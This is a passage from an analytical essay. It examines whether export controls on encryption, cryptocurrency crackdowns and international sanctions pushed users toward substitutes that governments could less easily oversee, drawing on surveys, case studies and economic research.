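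Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016), in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, repeated the 1999 survey. They collected about 600 products by appealing to readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter, and found more by searching app stores, Wikipedia and other sites. They counted 865 products, including 546 from outside the United States, and 44 per cent of the foreign products were free. Very few products from the 1999 survey were still on the list. They describe both foreign totals as lower bounds, so the fall from 805 in 1999 to 546 doesn't show that the foreign industry shrank.

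In 1997, with the controls in force, 41 per cent of the encryption products in a worldwide survey were foreign. In a 2016 survey, long after the government had lifted most of the controls, 63 per cent were. The two surveys used different methods, so the size of the rise means little. But if the controls had been the main reason for making encryption abroad, the foreign share would probably have fallen after they ended. It is also hard to argue that foreign makers simply kept the customers they won in the 1990s, because the old products have disappeared.

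### Customers who did go elsewhere

There is better evidence that some foreign companies won business because of the controls. Hoffman and colleagues collected advertisements that used American rules as a selling point. JCP, a British company, called American export products "crippled". Data Fellows in Finland promised much more security than exportable American products could offer. Cybernetica in Estonia advertised long keys and no back doors, and explained that Estonian law let it export its products almost anywhere.

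The German company Brokat, founded in 1994, is the clearest case. It sold internet banking software with stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. A committee advising the US government, quoted by Hoffman and colleagues, said that by 1998 Brokat had half of the European internet banking market. By then, encryption brought in no more than a tenth of Brokat's revenue. The company had used encryption to enter the market and then sold its customers other things, much like the exporters in Pindyck's account of hysteresis.

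But Brokat's customers may have kept using American software. Brokat advertised that its product could "top up" a weak browser for the length of a session, and Baltimore Technologies, based in Ireland and Britain, sold a similar add-on. A bank could keep using Netscape and add a European layer. These add-ons are evidence that foreign products displaced American ones in encryption, but also that many people still had 40-bit American browsers in 1999, since otherwise there would have been little business in strengthening them.

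### PGP

Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program, became the most famous example of software that spread abroad despite the export rules. The rules don't explain why it was written, though, because Philip Zimmermann wrote it in the United States, where anyone could legally use encryption of any strength. He gave it away on diskette and warned people not to use or download it abroad, but somebody else posted it to an internet discussion group, and copies reached other countries. Federal investigators looked into whether Zimmermann had broken the export laws, then closed the case in January 1996 without bringing charges.

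The government was concerned about widespread use of encryption abroad. The National Research Council's committee explained that two copies of a good encryption program abroad would pose no plausible threat, but 20 million might. The export rules contained nothing about how many people used a program, so officials had to use a law about individual exports to address mass use.

The rules did directly lead to a later version of PGP. Officials had already ruled that a textbook with encryption code printed in it could leave the country, but that a disk containing the same code could not. Network Associates, which bought Zimmermann's company in 1997, used this distinction. In 1998 it announced that a Swiss company had built its own version from specifications in a book by Zimmermann. A Dutch firm then sold that version under the PGP name. The controls moved development abroad in this case, but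 an American company had arranged the move and the product was much the same.

### SSLeay and OpenSSL

SSLeay was a free library of code that programmers could build into their own software to add SSL, the protocol that protected web connections. Eric Young wrote it in Australia, and in 1995 he and Tim Hudson put it on the internet with full-strength encryption, while American companies were still exporting browsers limited to 40-bit encryption. The most detailed account is *RSA Down Under* (McLellan, 1999). McLellan, who had long consulted for the parent company of RSA, an American encryption firm, describes strong demand from programmers abroad who felt that American vendors were selling them deliberately weakened products.

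That is good evidence that export controls helped SSLeay to spread, but a patent also helped. SSL relied on RSA's method, which was patented only in the United States, so Young could use it freely in Australia. SSLeay was also free, and its licence let companies put it into their own products. A programmer in Brazil might have chosen it for its price and licence even if Netscape had exported its strongest encryption.

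Young and Hudson later worked for C2Net, an American company that sold a web server called Stronghold. According to Inf's Lair (2017), a personal blog, C2Net had Stronghold developed in Europe and Australia so that it could sell strong encryption worldwide. The controls changed where C2Net developed its software, but its customers didn't have to leave an American supplier to get strong encryption.

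OpenSSL began because Young and Hudson decided to leave C2Net for RSA in 1998, which left the future of SSLeay uncertain, according to the project's own history, *Celebrating 20 years of OpenSSL* (2018). A group made up mostly of Apache web server developers tidied up the SSLeay code and released it under a new name on 23 December. The export controls had more effect on who could take part than on the project's founding. McLellan notes that American law barred Americans from joining this kind of international encryption project. The US government had therefore excluded its own programmers from a library that much of the internet went on to use. Schneier and colleagues still listed OpenSSL as an Australian product in 2016.

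Australia offered encryption developers little stability. Its export rules covered encryption software on disks but did not clearly cover downloads. McLellan wrote that Australia had "allowed" free distribution, and Peter Gutmann, a cryptography researcher in New Zealand, replied that it had merely been unable to prevent it (Gutmann (1999), in *Re: RSA Down Under*). In June 1998 an Australian defence official publicly suggested prosecuting Young and Hudson under a law on weapons of mass destruction, but a government minister quickly took a friendlier position. Early the next year another Australian company said officials had told it verbally that they would refuse a permit for its 448-bit product (reported in *The Age*, a Melbourne newspaper, and relayed by McLellan (1999) in *Re: Australian Crypto?*). New Zealand's rules were even less clear. According to *New Zealand Crypto Policy*, officials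 there put nothing in writing, and it took more than two months to find out how the restrictions worked.

SSLeay offered strong encryption free of charge, and no government could take back a copy once somebody had downloaded it. Those advantages probably mattered more to users than predictable rules, since Australia and New Zealand were unlikely places to find such rules.

### The case that the controls worked

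Senior intelligence officials told the National Research Council's committee that their ability to read foreign communications would inevitably decline. They wanted export controls to delay that decline and to preserve some influence over commercial products in the meantime. A list of 805 foreign encryption products is therefore weak evidence that the controls failed, because officials aimed to slow and limit the use of strong encryption, not to prevent it entirely.

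The committee concluded that the controls had significantly slowed the use of encryption. American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales, and few foreign companies could offer a word processor, browser or office system with encryption built in. A separate encryption program from a small foreign firm was less convenient, and large companies were reluctant to rely on software without an established supplier. The Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, investigated and found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption.

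Most people also used whatever came with the product. Netscape offered Americans a boxed browser with strong encryption, or a 40-bit version as a download. The download was far more widely used, even in the United States, because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module that American customers could replace, but the committee expected that many would not bother. Selling two versions was expensive, so the export limit weakened the encryption Americans used at home. The FBI told the committee that this may well have slowed the spread of encryption within the United States. Web software kept supporting the weakened ciphers long after the rules changed, and in 2015 researchers found flaws that let attackers exploit them.

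This defence also has a problem, because encryption was not widely used in the United States either, where no law restricted it. Many people weren't interested in security, and the committee thought that both this and the controls explained the low use abroad. The American market is not a useful comparison group, because the export rules affected it too.

The commercial damage is just as hard to measure. The committee couldn't estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. A customer who chose a foreign supplier might have wanted stronger encryption or a lower price, and often didn't tell the American company why it had lost the sale. In 1999 the Bureau of Export Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that handled licences, argued that American companies still dominated the world software market and that their position did not seem seriously threatened.

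In the 1998 financial year, the Bureau received 1,753 applications for encryption exports. It refused only 13, less than 1%, and returned another 165 without a decision. But companies had told the committee two years earlier that they often didn't apply because officials had warned them in preliminary talks that their applications would fail. The refusal rate could therefore be low because most refusals happened informally, before companies applied.

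### Strict rules or unpredictable ones?

Companies of all sizes gave evidence to the committee, and virtually all complained that licensing was unpredictable. The government could refuse a licence for classified reasons it was not allowed to explain. One company wanted to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices. Its government contacts said approval would be a formality, but the company was still waiting more than a year later. Even if the written rule stayed the same for years, a company didn't know what it allowed until officials had ruled on its product, which is slightly different from a rule that keeps changing.

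In one case, unpredictable licensing does seem to have sent a sale abroad. An American bank wanted encryption for a branch in China. Banks normally had little trouble getting permission, but the State Department held up the export because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss firm got the contract. Some foreign customers also avoided American suppliers because they knew licences took a long time. They were responding to a predictable delay, so their behaviour is better evidence about the effects of strictness than of unpredictability.

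Uncertainty about licensing mostly affected sellers, and it often led them to put less encryption in their products. Companies couldn't recover the money they spent on development, so they were reluctant to spend it on features that might make a product impossible to export. Small companies without specialist lawyers were the most likely to leave encryption out. One company even removed functions for checking users' identities, which it could probably have exported without difficulty. Unpredictable licensing therefore helped the government keep communications readable, at least for a while, which is the opposite of what we would expect if volatile rules drove users to less governable alternatives.

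The foreign advertisements also suggest that strictness rather than volatility drove users away. The sellers complained about 40-bit keys and back doors, and hardly ever about changing rules. JCP could have called American products "crippled" even if Congress had fixed the limit at 40 bits permanently. The timing fits too, because Brokat and SSLeay appeared in 1994 and 1995, when the 40-bit limit had been in place for two or three years without any sudden tightening.

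The repeated key-recovery proposals may be an exception. Each version raised the possibility that American products would contain a key for the US government, though the government never required this. The committee that described Brokat's success also reported that European governments and companies were falsely telling customers that all American encryption had a back door. Utimaco, a German company, promised customers that no national rule would force it to deposit their keys. Buyers who listened to such promises were reacting to what the US government might do next. Even so, a single, firm announcement of compulsory key recovery would probably have frightened them more than several years of changing proposals did.

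McLellan also argued that an export licensing system can be almost invisible to customers if it is fast and predictable enough. That may be right when most applications are approved, but a bank that needed 128-bit encryption would still have gone to Brokat if the licence was refused, however quickly and predictably.

### Less governable or more secure?

Foreign products were harder for the US government to govern. A company applying for an export licence had to show officials how its product worked, and sometimes changed the design to get approval. A foreign company had no such obligation and was more likely to listen to its own government. The National Research Council's committee warned that strict controls could eventually leave the United States with less influence over encryption than milder ones would.

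Some substitutes were easier to govern than others. SSLeay was free software, and nobody could withdraw a copy or find out who had one. From 1999 its programmers, Young and Hudson, worked for the Australian branch of RSA, an American company. That branch was much easier to supervise. It opened partly to get round the American export limits, according to a *Wired* report that Choate (1999), in *RSA goes downunder*, forwarded to a mailing list. But it also negotiated with the American and Australian governments. Young rewrote parts of the code to prove that none of it came from the United States, and Australia gave RSA a licence that required routine reports and excluded a few countries.

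The authorities mainly wanted to govern encryption so that they could read messages, but if a key is short enough for an intelligence agency to break, anyone else with a fast computer can break it too. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke a 40-bit key in eight days on one $83,000 machine. A bank that switched from 40-bit to 128-bit encryption therefore became harder both for the NSA to monitor and for thieves to rob. The committee thought wide use of encryption would do more good than harm overall, though it wanted the government to relax the export controls gradually and keep some of them.

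Police and intelligence agencies lost some access to communications, since a criminal who used PGP properly could keep messages from investigators who had a valid court order. When the Clinton administration gave up most of the export controls in 1999, it asked Congress for $80 million over four years for an FBI centre that would help investigators deal with encrypted evidence.

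## Where did cryptocurrency mining and trading go after crackdowns?

Cryptocurrency businesses need machines, electricity and bank accounts, so researchers can follow what happened to them after a crackdown more closely than they can follow the spread of PGP, copies of which could cross a border without leaving a trace.

A cryptocurrency is a digital currency that no central bank runs. In Bitcoin, the largest, people called miners compete to add each new batch of payments to a shared record. Their computers guess at the answer to a mathematical puzzle, and the miner who finds it first receives new coins. Mining takes specialised machines and a lot of electricity, so miners look for cheap power. Most other people get their coins from an exchange, a company that matches buyers with sellers and usually needs a bank to handle customers' money. In person-to-person trading, the buyer pays the seller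 directly, often by bank transfer, though a website may introduce them.

### China's exchanges

China restricted trading first and mining four years later. In early 2017 its central bank announced inspections of the largest exchanges, and traders feared a crackdown. Within a month, the share of world Bitcoin trading on China's three big exchanges fell from 98 per cent to below 20 per cent, according to Rhodium Group's *Decoding Cryptocurrency in China*. That September the government closed the exchanges and banned initial coin offerings, in which a project raises money by selling newly created coins. Fulco, in the business magazine *CKGSB Knowledge*, puts China's share of world trading at 90 per cent before the closures and 1 per cent afterwards, but Rhodium's figures suggest that much of the fall came before then.

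The February collapse came after inspectors had arrived but with no ban in place, so it may show how strongly people react to the fear of a rule. However, Rhodium Group describes Chinese trading as effectively suspended until May, so many customers may have had no choice.

Some of the trading moved elsewhere. Borri and Shaknov found that as trading volumes dropped in China, they rose sharply in Korean won, Japanese yen and US dollars, and on Chinese person-to-person platforms (*Regulation Spillovers across Cryptocurrency Markets*, 2020). Bitcoin also became relatively more expensive in those markets, which is consistent with buyers having moved there.

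The shift to person-to-person trading fits the claim about less governable substitutes well. An exchange can report on all its customers at once, but officials learn very little from a bank transfer between two strangers. These traders weren't necessarily breaking the law, though. Shen (2021) notes in *New developments on regulation of cryptocurrency in China* that even then no Chinese law stopped investors from holding or trading cryptocurrency.

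### The mining ban

The 2017 measures did not restrict mining. *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that China had 75.5 per cent of the world's Bitcoin mining in September 2019. The figure comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research centre. Many governments and researchers use its map of mining.

China's national ban on Bitcoin mining came quickly. In February 2021 the province of Inner Mongolia proposed to bar new mines but let existing ones continue. On 21 May a committee of China's State Council promised a crackdown on all Bitcoin mining, and within four weeks the four provinces with about 90 per cent of Chinese mining had ordered it to stop. *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries*, a National University of Singapore working paper by George, Han and Salvo (2026), found no sign that miners had seen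 the ban coming. Neither electricity use in the mining provinces nor exports of mining machines had changed beforehand. In September the government extended the ban to the whole sector, including trading.

No official register lists the world's miners, so the Cambridge centre estimates their locations using data from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards. A pool can see the internet address of each miner who connects to it. Four pools, with about 37 per cent of Bitcoin's computing power between them, gave the centre totals by location. The method assumes that miners in these pools are typical and that their internet addresses match their real locations. Miners can hide their location, however, by connecting through a proxy, a relay in another place. The centre's map has shown about 3 per cent of world mining in Germany and 2 per cent in Ireland,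 although the centre knows of no significant mining in either country.

According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), China's mapped share of Bitcoin mining fell to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 22.3 per cent in September. It was 21.1 per cent in January 2022. Miners could hardly have found or built secret sites on that scale in a month. The centre thinks it more likely that many kept mining all summer behind foreign proxies, then felt safe enough to use Chinese ones. Nearby proxies are more profitable because connection delays cost miners money.

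Most Chinese mining machines probably stopped at first. Miners can disguise their location but not the network's total computing power, which anyone can estimate from how fast miners solve the puzzles. That total was lowest on 27 June, and George and colleagues found that the drop closely matched China's measured share before the ban. Concealment therefore explains China's measured share of zero in July and August, when the total was already recovering, better than it explains the collapse in June.

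In April 2021 a coal mine flooded in Xinjiang, in western China, and the safety inspections that followed shut several power stations. *Bitcoin Blackout* (Scharnowski and Shi, 2022) documents a fall of about 25 per cent in Bitcoin's computing power. Cambridge's map put about 36 per cent of world mining in Xinjiang at that time. Either the map overstated Xinjiang's share somewhat or some miners there kept their power, but the map was right that a large part of the industry was in one province.

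Illegal mining in China has continued. Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* reported that China had 14 per cent of global bitcoin mining at the end of October 2025, a figure from Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*. A miner in Xinjiang told Reuters that the province had a lot of electricity it couldn't send elsewhere. Canaan, which makes mining machines, earned 30.3 per cent of its revenue in China in 2024, up from 2.8 per cent in 2022. In *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, Philpot reports that China's share had slipped to 12.2 per cent by mid-2026 and that authorities in Xinjiang were still closing underground sites.

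| Date | China | United States | Kazakhstan | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | 4.1% | 1.4% | Rauchs |
| April 2021 | 46% | 16.8% | 8.2% | Rauchs |
| August 2021 | 0% | 35.4% | 18.1% | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 37.8% | 13.2% | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| October 2025 | 14.1% | 37.8% | 2.1% | Hashrate Index |
| June 2026 | 12.2% | 36.7% | about 1.6% | Philpot |

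The last two rows use a different method. Hashrate Index explains in *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* that it combines pool data with sales of mining machines and the use of mining software. The fall in China's share from 21 to 14 per cent may therefore be partly an effect of the method. The whole network also grew enormously, and China's measured computing power rose from about 30 exahashes per second in September 2021 to about 145 in late 2025 (an exahash is a billion billion guesses). The number of machines grew by much less, because newer machines make many more guesses for the same electricity.

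### Where the machines went

George and colleagues measured the ban's effects through electricity use, which miners can't disguise with a proxy. They compared China's four main mining provinces with its other provinces, before and after May 2021, allowing for weather, seasons and each province's existing trend. Monthly electricity use fell by about 5 per cent in the average mining province. Across all four, the fall was 4,679 gigawatt-hours, about as much as Portugal uses in a month. Use fell in every mining province except Sichuan. Miners there may have gone into hiding, helped by the province's many small dams, and local officials were slower to enforce the ban.

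According to customs data, Chinese exports of mining equipment to other mining countries rose by 30 per cent relative to similar products, mostly because of shipments to the United States. American imports of mining machines rose by 58 per cent relative to similar products, and the machines went mainly to states that already had large mines, such as Texas and Georgia. Electricity use in the five main mining states rose by 2.4 per cent, and the extra power came largely from old coal plants.

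George and colleagues then analysed the two countries together and estimated leakage, the share of China's reduction offset by increases in the United States, at 31 per cent for electricity use and 37 per cent for fossil-fuel generation. These figures depend on the method. Chinese electricity use fell by 6,768 gigawatt-hours a month in the combined analysis, compared with 4,679 in the separate one, while the American increase was almost the same in both. Using the separate estimates instead would put leakage in electricity use at 44 per cent.

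The calculation also leaves out every country except China and the United States. George and colleagues found little change in other mining countries as a group, but Kazakhstan's share on the Cambridge map more than doubled between April and August 2021. This growth was brief, as power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown interrupted mining that winter, and the government raised taxes on miners and pursued unregistered ones.

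The United States was a poor place to escape oversight. Miners there mostly run industrial sites that are hard to hide, and several of the largest are listed companies that publish accounts. When machines moved there from China, the power to switch them off passed from the Chinese government to the American one. The move probably also made world mining easier to observe for any authority that wanted to regulate it as a whole, for example to limit its emissions.

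The miners who became less governable were those who stayed in China, because they could operate openly before the ban and had good reason to hide from the state afterwards. They could still be detected, however. According to Forkast's *China banned Bitcoin mining and became world’s No.2 Bitcoin miner*, officials looked for unusual electricity use and connections to mining pools, and some provinces charged miners penalty rates for power.

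It is much harder to say how far unpredictability was responsible. The 2021 ban was both total and sudden, so we can't separate the effects of its severity from those of its suddenness. China's share of mining had already dropped from 75.5 to 46 per cent before the ban, which might mean that miners had learned to spread their risk after years of partial restrictions. But the network was growing, so China's share could have fallen without any miners leaving, and American mining was expanding fast for other reasons, including cheap power.

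The way miners build is a better sign of hedging. George and colleagues note that miners facing regulatory uncertainty often put their machines in shipping containers that they can move quickly, much like the firms in Pindyck's example that pay extra for flexible equipment. Chinese miners were also used to moving. During the 2020 rainy season, when hydropower was cheap, Sichuan's share of the country's mining rose from 14.9 to 61.1 per cent as miners brought their machines south from Xinjiang. An industry that moves every year for cheaper electricity has low switching costs, so a ban on mining should displace it more easily than a ban on an AI model would displace a law firm that has built its work around that model.

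The same working paper also covers a drastic but widely expected change. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, ended mining on 15 September 2022 and replaced it with a system in which people deposit coins for the chance to verify payments. Its founder had envisaged the switch since Ethereum's launch in 2015, and developers had been testing the new system since 2020. No government ordered the switch, but for Ethereum miners it had the same effect as a complete ban with years of warning.

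Many miners switched their machines to other currencies. George and colleagues estimate that this offset about 30 per cent of the reduction in mining, almost the same proportion as after China's sudden ban. The match could be a coincidence, since one figure compares computing power around a single day and the other compares electricity use over two years. Still, long notice didn't prevent displacement, because people who own expensive machines will look for other uses for them.

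### India and Nigeria

India and Nigeria are more useful for studying volatility because both imposed a ban and later reversed it. In April 2018 India's central bank gave banks three months to stop serving cryptocurrency businesses. Owning coins remained legal, but people could no longer pay rupees into an exchange through their banks. Some exchanges closed, and others began matching buyers and sellers who paid each other directly. In March 2020 the Supreme Court struck the order down as disproportionate. Indian exchanges then grew rapidly, so the ban hadn't driven customers away for good, although some of that growth may have come from the cryptocurrency boom that soon took place almost everywhere.

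In February 2022 the Indian government announced a 30 per cent tax on cryptocurrency gains, starting in April, and a 1 per cent deduction from each sale, starting in July. The deduction is ruinous for traders who buy and sell many times a day on thin margins, which gave them good reason to look for a foreign exchange that did not collect it. But prices fell worldwide that year, so a drop in trading on Indian exchanges would not by itself show that customers had gone abroad.

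Traders had five months' warning of the deduction, so any who left were probably responding to its cost, though the earlier ban may have made some of them more willing to leave. India later extended its enforcement to the foreign exchanges. In December 2023 its Financial Intelligence Unit, which polices money laundering, sent notices to nine of them for operating without registration and asked the government to block their websites. Binance, the world's largest exchange, registered the following year and paid a fine.

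Nigeria acted with less warning. In February 2021 its central bank ordered banks to immediately close the accounts of customers who dealt in cryptocurrency. Many Nigerians turned to person-to-person trading, which needed no new infrastructure, only ordinary transfers that didn't mention what they were for. Such transfers are hard to identify, so it's unclear how much trading moved. But the ban didn't stop Nigerians from using cryptocurrency, and banks could no longer openly serve the exchanges and monitor them as customers.

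Nigeria's central bank lifted the ban in December 2023 and let banks serve licensed cryptocurrency companies, but person-to-person trading continued. In early 2024 the government blamed traders on Binance for weakening the country's currency, the naira, and detained two of the company's executives. That May the securities regulator was planning to remove the naira from person-to-person platforms. People seem to have kept trading this way after the ban ended, as the theory of sunk costs would predict. But the naira was losing value quickly and dollars were scarce, so many Nigerians would have wanted a way to buy cryptocurrency even under a stable ban.

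### Why a larger study found almost nothing

People write about China, India and Nigeria because mining or trading visibly moved after their crackdowns. Feinstein and Werbach (2021), in *The Impact of Cryptocurrency Regulation on Trading Markets*, avoided that bias by collecting dozens of major government actions in six large markets, including the United States, China, Japan and South Korea. The actions ranged from licensing schemes and tax rulings to prosecutions and bans. They checked whether Bitcoin and Ethereum trading on 56 exchanges rose or fell abnormally immediately after each action.

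*The Dog that Didn't Bark* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020) found no systematic sign, across hundreds of versions of its analysis, that cryptocurrency traders left or entered a country after it took regulatory action. It also found no significant shift away from the United States, where the industry complained about uncertain rules. It argues that these results should make people doubt warnings that regulation will drive away other industries, because a trader can change exchanges far more easily than a manufacturer can move a factory.

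That is a fair challenge to the assumption that regulation drives users away, but the estimates are very imprecise. In The Regulatory Review's *Does Regulation Chill Cryptocurrency Trading?* (2020), Feinstein and Werbach acknowledge that for some of the 23 American actions they studied, the data could not rule out either a complete halt in trading or a rise of more than 100 per cent. A study this imprecise could easily miss a loss of 10 or 20 per cent of a country's trade.

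Feinstein and Werbach's study also measured something narrower than the case studies did. An analysis of trading straight after an announcement will miss customers who wait to see whether the rule lasts, which is often sensible when switching is expensive or difficult. Data from exchanges don't show private trades like those in Nigeria. Trading in smaller cryptocurrencies may also follow different patterns from trading in Bitcoin and Ethereum. Feinstein and Werbach accept that American securities rules led many initial coin offerings to register in other countries.

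The severity of the rules probably matters most. An ordinary trader has little reason to leave over a new reporting duty but has no choice if every exchange is closed. Feinstein and Werbach themselves note that a few countries' "hard bans" did affect activity. Auer and Claessens, in *Cryptocurrency Market Reactions to Regulatory News*, found that trading volumes and numbers of users respond substantially to regulatory news. Markets reacted worst to news of general bans or of treating cryptocurrencies as securities. An earlier version of that research, *Regulating cryptocurrencies*, suggests that governments can affect cryptocurrency markets because these markets depend on regulated financial institutions and are partly separate from one country to the next. Moving to a foreign exchange is therefore not easy, because the customer still needs a way to get money in and out.

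The earlier version also found strong gains when news pointed to legal frameworks designed specifically for cryptocurrencies. Traders may have welcomed the prospect of clear, stable rules, but they may just as well have expected milder ones, because a government that writes such a framework signals that it is unlikely to ban the technology.

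## Do sanctions create alternatives that escape the sanctioning state's reach?

When a government imposes international sanctions, it forbids dealings with a country, company or person. The ban hurts most when it covers a service that the target can't easily replace, as banks are for cryptocurrency traders.

### Chokepoints

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why a few states have so much of this power. Global networks tend to develop hubs that carry most of the traffic. SWIFT, a company based in Belgium, is the hub for payment messages. More than 11,000 institutions use it to tell one another about payments, but it doesn't move the money itself. A bank that loses access to SWIFT can still pay a foreign bank in principle, but the two must find another way to exchange instructions.

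A state with legal authority over a network's hub can collect information about everybody who uses the network, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also cut somebody off, which they call the chokepoint effect. SWIFT refused to share its records with an anti-money-laundering body in 1992. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained the records by subpoena, which was easier because SWIFT kept a copy in Virginia. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks.

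These two effects correspond to two parts of governability, the ability to see use and the ability to withdraw access. When a target leaves the hub, the sanctioning state loses both abilities. Farrell and Newman expect heavy use of chokepoints to encourage targets to leave, along with states that only fear becoming targets. They think states remain in a network only as long as staying is less burdensome than leaving. After Western politicians talked in 2014 about cutting Russia off from SWIFT, President Putin said the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on".

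A substitute built to escape sanctions is almost by definition less governable by the sanctioning state, but not necessarily by other authorities. A Russian bank card that the United States can't block still has an issuing bank, a named holder and a regulator. An old oil tanker with a false registration and no reliable insurer, however, may have nobody behind it who will pay for a spill.

### Russia's cards and payment messages

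After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, American sanctions led Visa and Mastercard to stop serving several Russian banks. That year Russia's central bank set up a national company to process card payments and issue a domestic card, Mir. According to DL News, a financial news site, adoption of Mir picked up only after the government required public-sector employers to pay wages to Mir cards in 2017. Mir had only 25.7 per cent of the Russian card market at the end of 2021.

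Visa and Mastercard withdrew from Russia in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Their cards issued by Russian banks stopped working abroad but kept working in Russia, because the national company was already processing domestic payments. The cards still work there, though their share of the Russian market had fallen below 17 per cent by May 2026, as Interfax's *Share of Visa, Mastercard on Russian market less than 17%* (2026) reports. Russian banks had issued 493.9 million Mir cards by April 2026, according to the Bank of Russia's *National Payment System* (2026).

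The Russian state paid for a backup payment system for the whole country, like the standby in the earlier worked example. Most ordinary cardholders stayed with Visa until the government moved them or Visa left, rather than revising their expectations and switching on their own.

Russia's Mir payment card is of little use abroad. Outside Russia, it works only in Belarus and two breakaway regions of Georgia, with limited acceptance in Cuba, Armenia, Vietnam and Tajikistan, according to the Russian news site www1.ru (2025).

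The central bank's substitute for SWIFT, called SPFS, has also done much better inside Russia than abroad. By April 2024 it carried more than 98 per cent of domestic financial messages, according to TASS's *Almost 100% of financial transactions inside Russia go through domestic SWIFT equivalent*. At the end of that year it had 177 foreign participants, according to TASS's *Participants from 24 countries connected to Bank of Russia’s Financial Messaging System*. Russian users still sent 18 million messages through SWIFT in 2024, down from 70 million in 2022, according to the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Not a Single russian Bank Has Been Able to Regain Access* (2025), which is not a neutral source.

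The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, warned in *Sanctions Risk for Foreign Financial Institutions that Join Russian Financial Messaging System* (2024) that it could sanction any foreign bank that joined SPFS, Russia's financial messaging system. The European Union had imposed its own measures on SPFS that June. So although the United States can't read or stop a message between two Russian banks, it can still discourage a bank in a third country from connecting to them.

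Mir and SPFS both depend on the Russian central bank, so Moscow can easily monitor and control them. If anything, the authorities can now more easily cut off a Russian dissident who used to pay with a Visa card.

### China's payment system

China launched its Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) in 2015. CIPS carries payment messages and also settles the payments in yuan. It would be useful to China even without sanctions, because the government wants more foreign trade to use its currency. CIPS processed 175 trillion yuan in 2024, 43 per cent more than the year before, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025).

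Recent growth has been uneven. FXC Intelligence (2026), which analyses the payments industry, reports that average daily volume reached a record 920.5 billion yuan in March 2026, after American attacks on Iran and renewed threats to sanction countries that helped it. By May it had fallen to 674 billion, still 5 per cent more than a year earlier. The March increase may reflect banks and traders trying to protect themselves from American policy, but Middle Eastern oil buyers also needed more yuan at the time, and most of the increase soon disappeared.

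CIPS is also a very incomplete replacement for SWIFT. It had 1,791 participating institutions in early 2026, and it relied on SWIFT to carry the messages for a large proportion of its transactions. As long as it relies on SWIFT, governments with authority over SWIFT can still learn about many of these payments. The yuan accounted for less than 3 per cent of payments through SWIFT in June 2026, compared with 51 per cent for the dollar.

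China's central bank writes the rules for CIPS. It revised them in December 2025 to cover matters such as how participants register accounts and manage their funds, according to EHangzhou's *China revises rules for cross-border RMB payment system* (2026). A foreign bank that joins to escape American pressure therefore becomes more exposed to Chinese pressure. That exposure matters because, as Foreign Affairs' *The Weaponized World Economy*, a later article by Farrell and Newman, argues, other states have begun to use economic chokepoints against the United States.

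### Huawei's phone software

Software can be a chokepoint too, because a supplier can refuse to license a program or stop updating it. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, on a list of companies that American firms may not supply without a licence. Huawei's phones ran Android. Huawei could still use the open-source parts of Android, but Google could no longer provide its own apps and app store for new Huawei models. This made the phones very hard to sell in Europe but mattered little in China, where Google's services were already mostly unavailable.

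Within days the Department issued a 90-day licence that let American companies keep supporting existing Huawei phones and networks. It renewed this licence five times, for six weeks to three months at a time, and let it lapse in August 2020, so for over a year nobody could be sure of the rules more than three months ahead.

Huawei developed its own operating system mainly in response to the strict and stable part of the rule, so the case is not an ideal test of volatility. The temporary licence covered only phones that were on sale before the listing. Huawei needed its own system for new models, and the ban on Google's apps for those models applied from the start and was never lifted.

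Huawei's timing does fit the theory of waiting. Two months before the listing, an executive said the company had its own system ready as a fallback. Huawei presented that system, HarmonyOS, in August 2019, but used it on a television and said it would rather keep Android on its phones. It had some reason to hope it could, since President Trump had said in June that American companies could resume some sales. HarmonyOS reached phones in June 2021, after the last temporary licence had lapsed, and in October 2024 Huawei released a version that no longer ran Android apps. By then the fallback had become a replacement, and a change in US policy would probably not have reversed that.

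An earlier American ban may have encouraged Huawei to prepare. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company, then lifted the ban within three months. Farrell and Newman write that the ZTE decision seems to have made China's government reconsider its dependence on foreign chips. But Huawei had reportedly begun work on an operating system in 2012, so the ZTE ban can't explain why the project began.

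According to the market researcher Counterpoint, HarmonyOS ran on 17 per cent of smartphones sold in China in early 2024, just ahead of Apple's 16 per cent, but on only about 4 per cent of those sold worldwide. Huawei also lost most of its foreign phone business, though later American limits on its chips were a major cause. HarmonyOS has user accounts and an app store, and Huawei decides which apps to allow. The Chinese government can give Huawei orders about both the accounts and the apps, so it gained roughly the control that the United States lost.

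### Tankers outside Western insurance

Farrell and Newman point out that the world oil market has no single hub to control. Western governments found a partial hub in shipping insurance. A group of 12 mutual insurers covers about 95 per cent of the world's tankers against risks such as oil spills. From December 2022 the G7 countries and the European Union let their companies insure or carry Russian crude bound for other countries only if it sold for $60 a barrel or less. The European Union and Britain have since lowered their limit to $44.10.

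Russia responded to sanctions by building a "shadow fleet" of tankers that operate without Western services. Some of these tankers also switch off the transmitters that broadcast their identity and position. Researchers call ships that do this "dark". Dark ships also include tankers that carry oil for other countries under sanctions.

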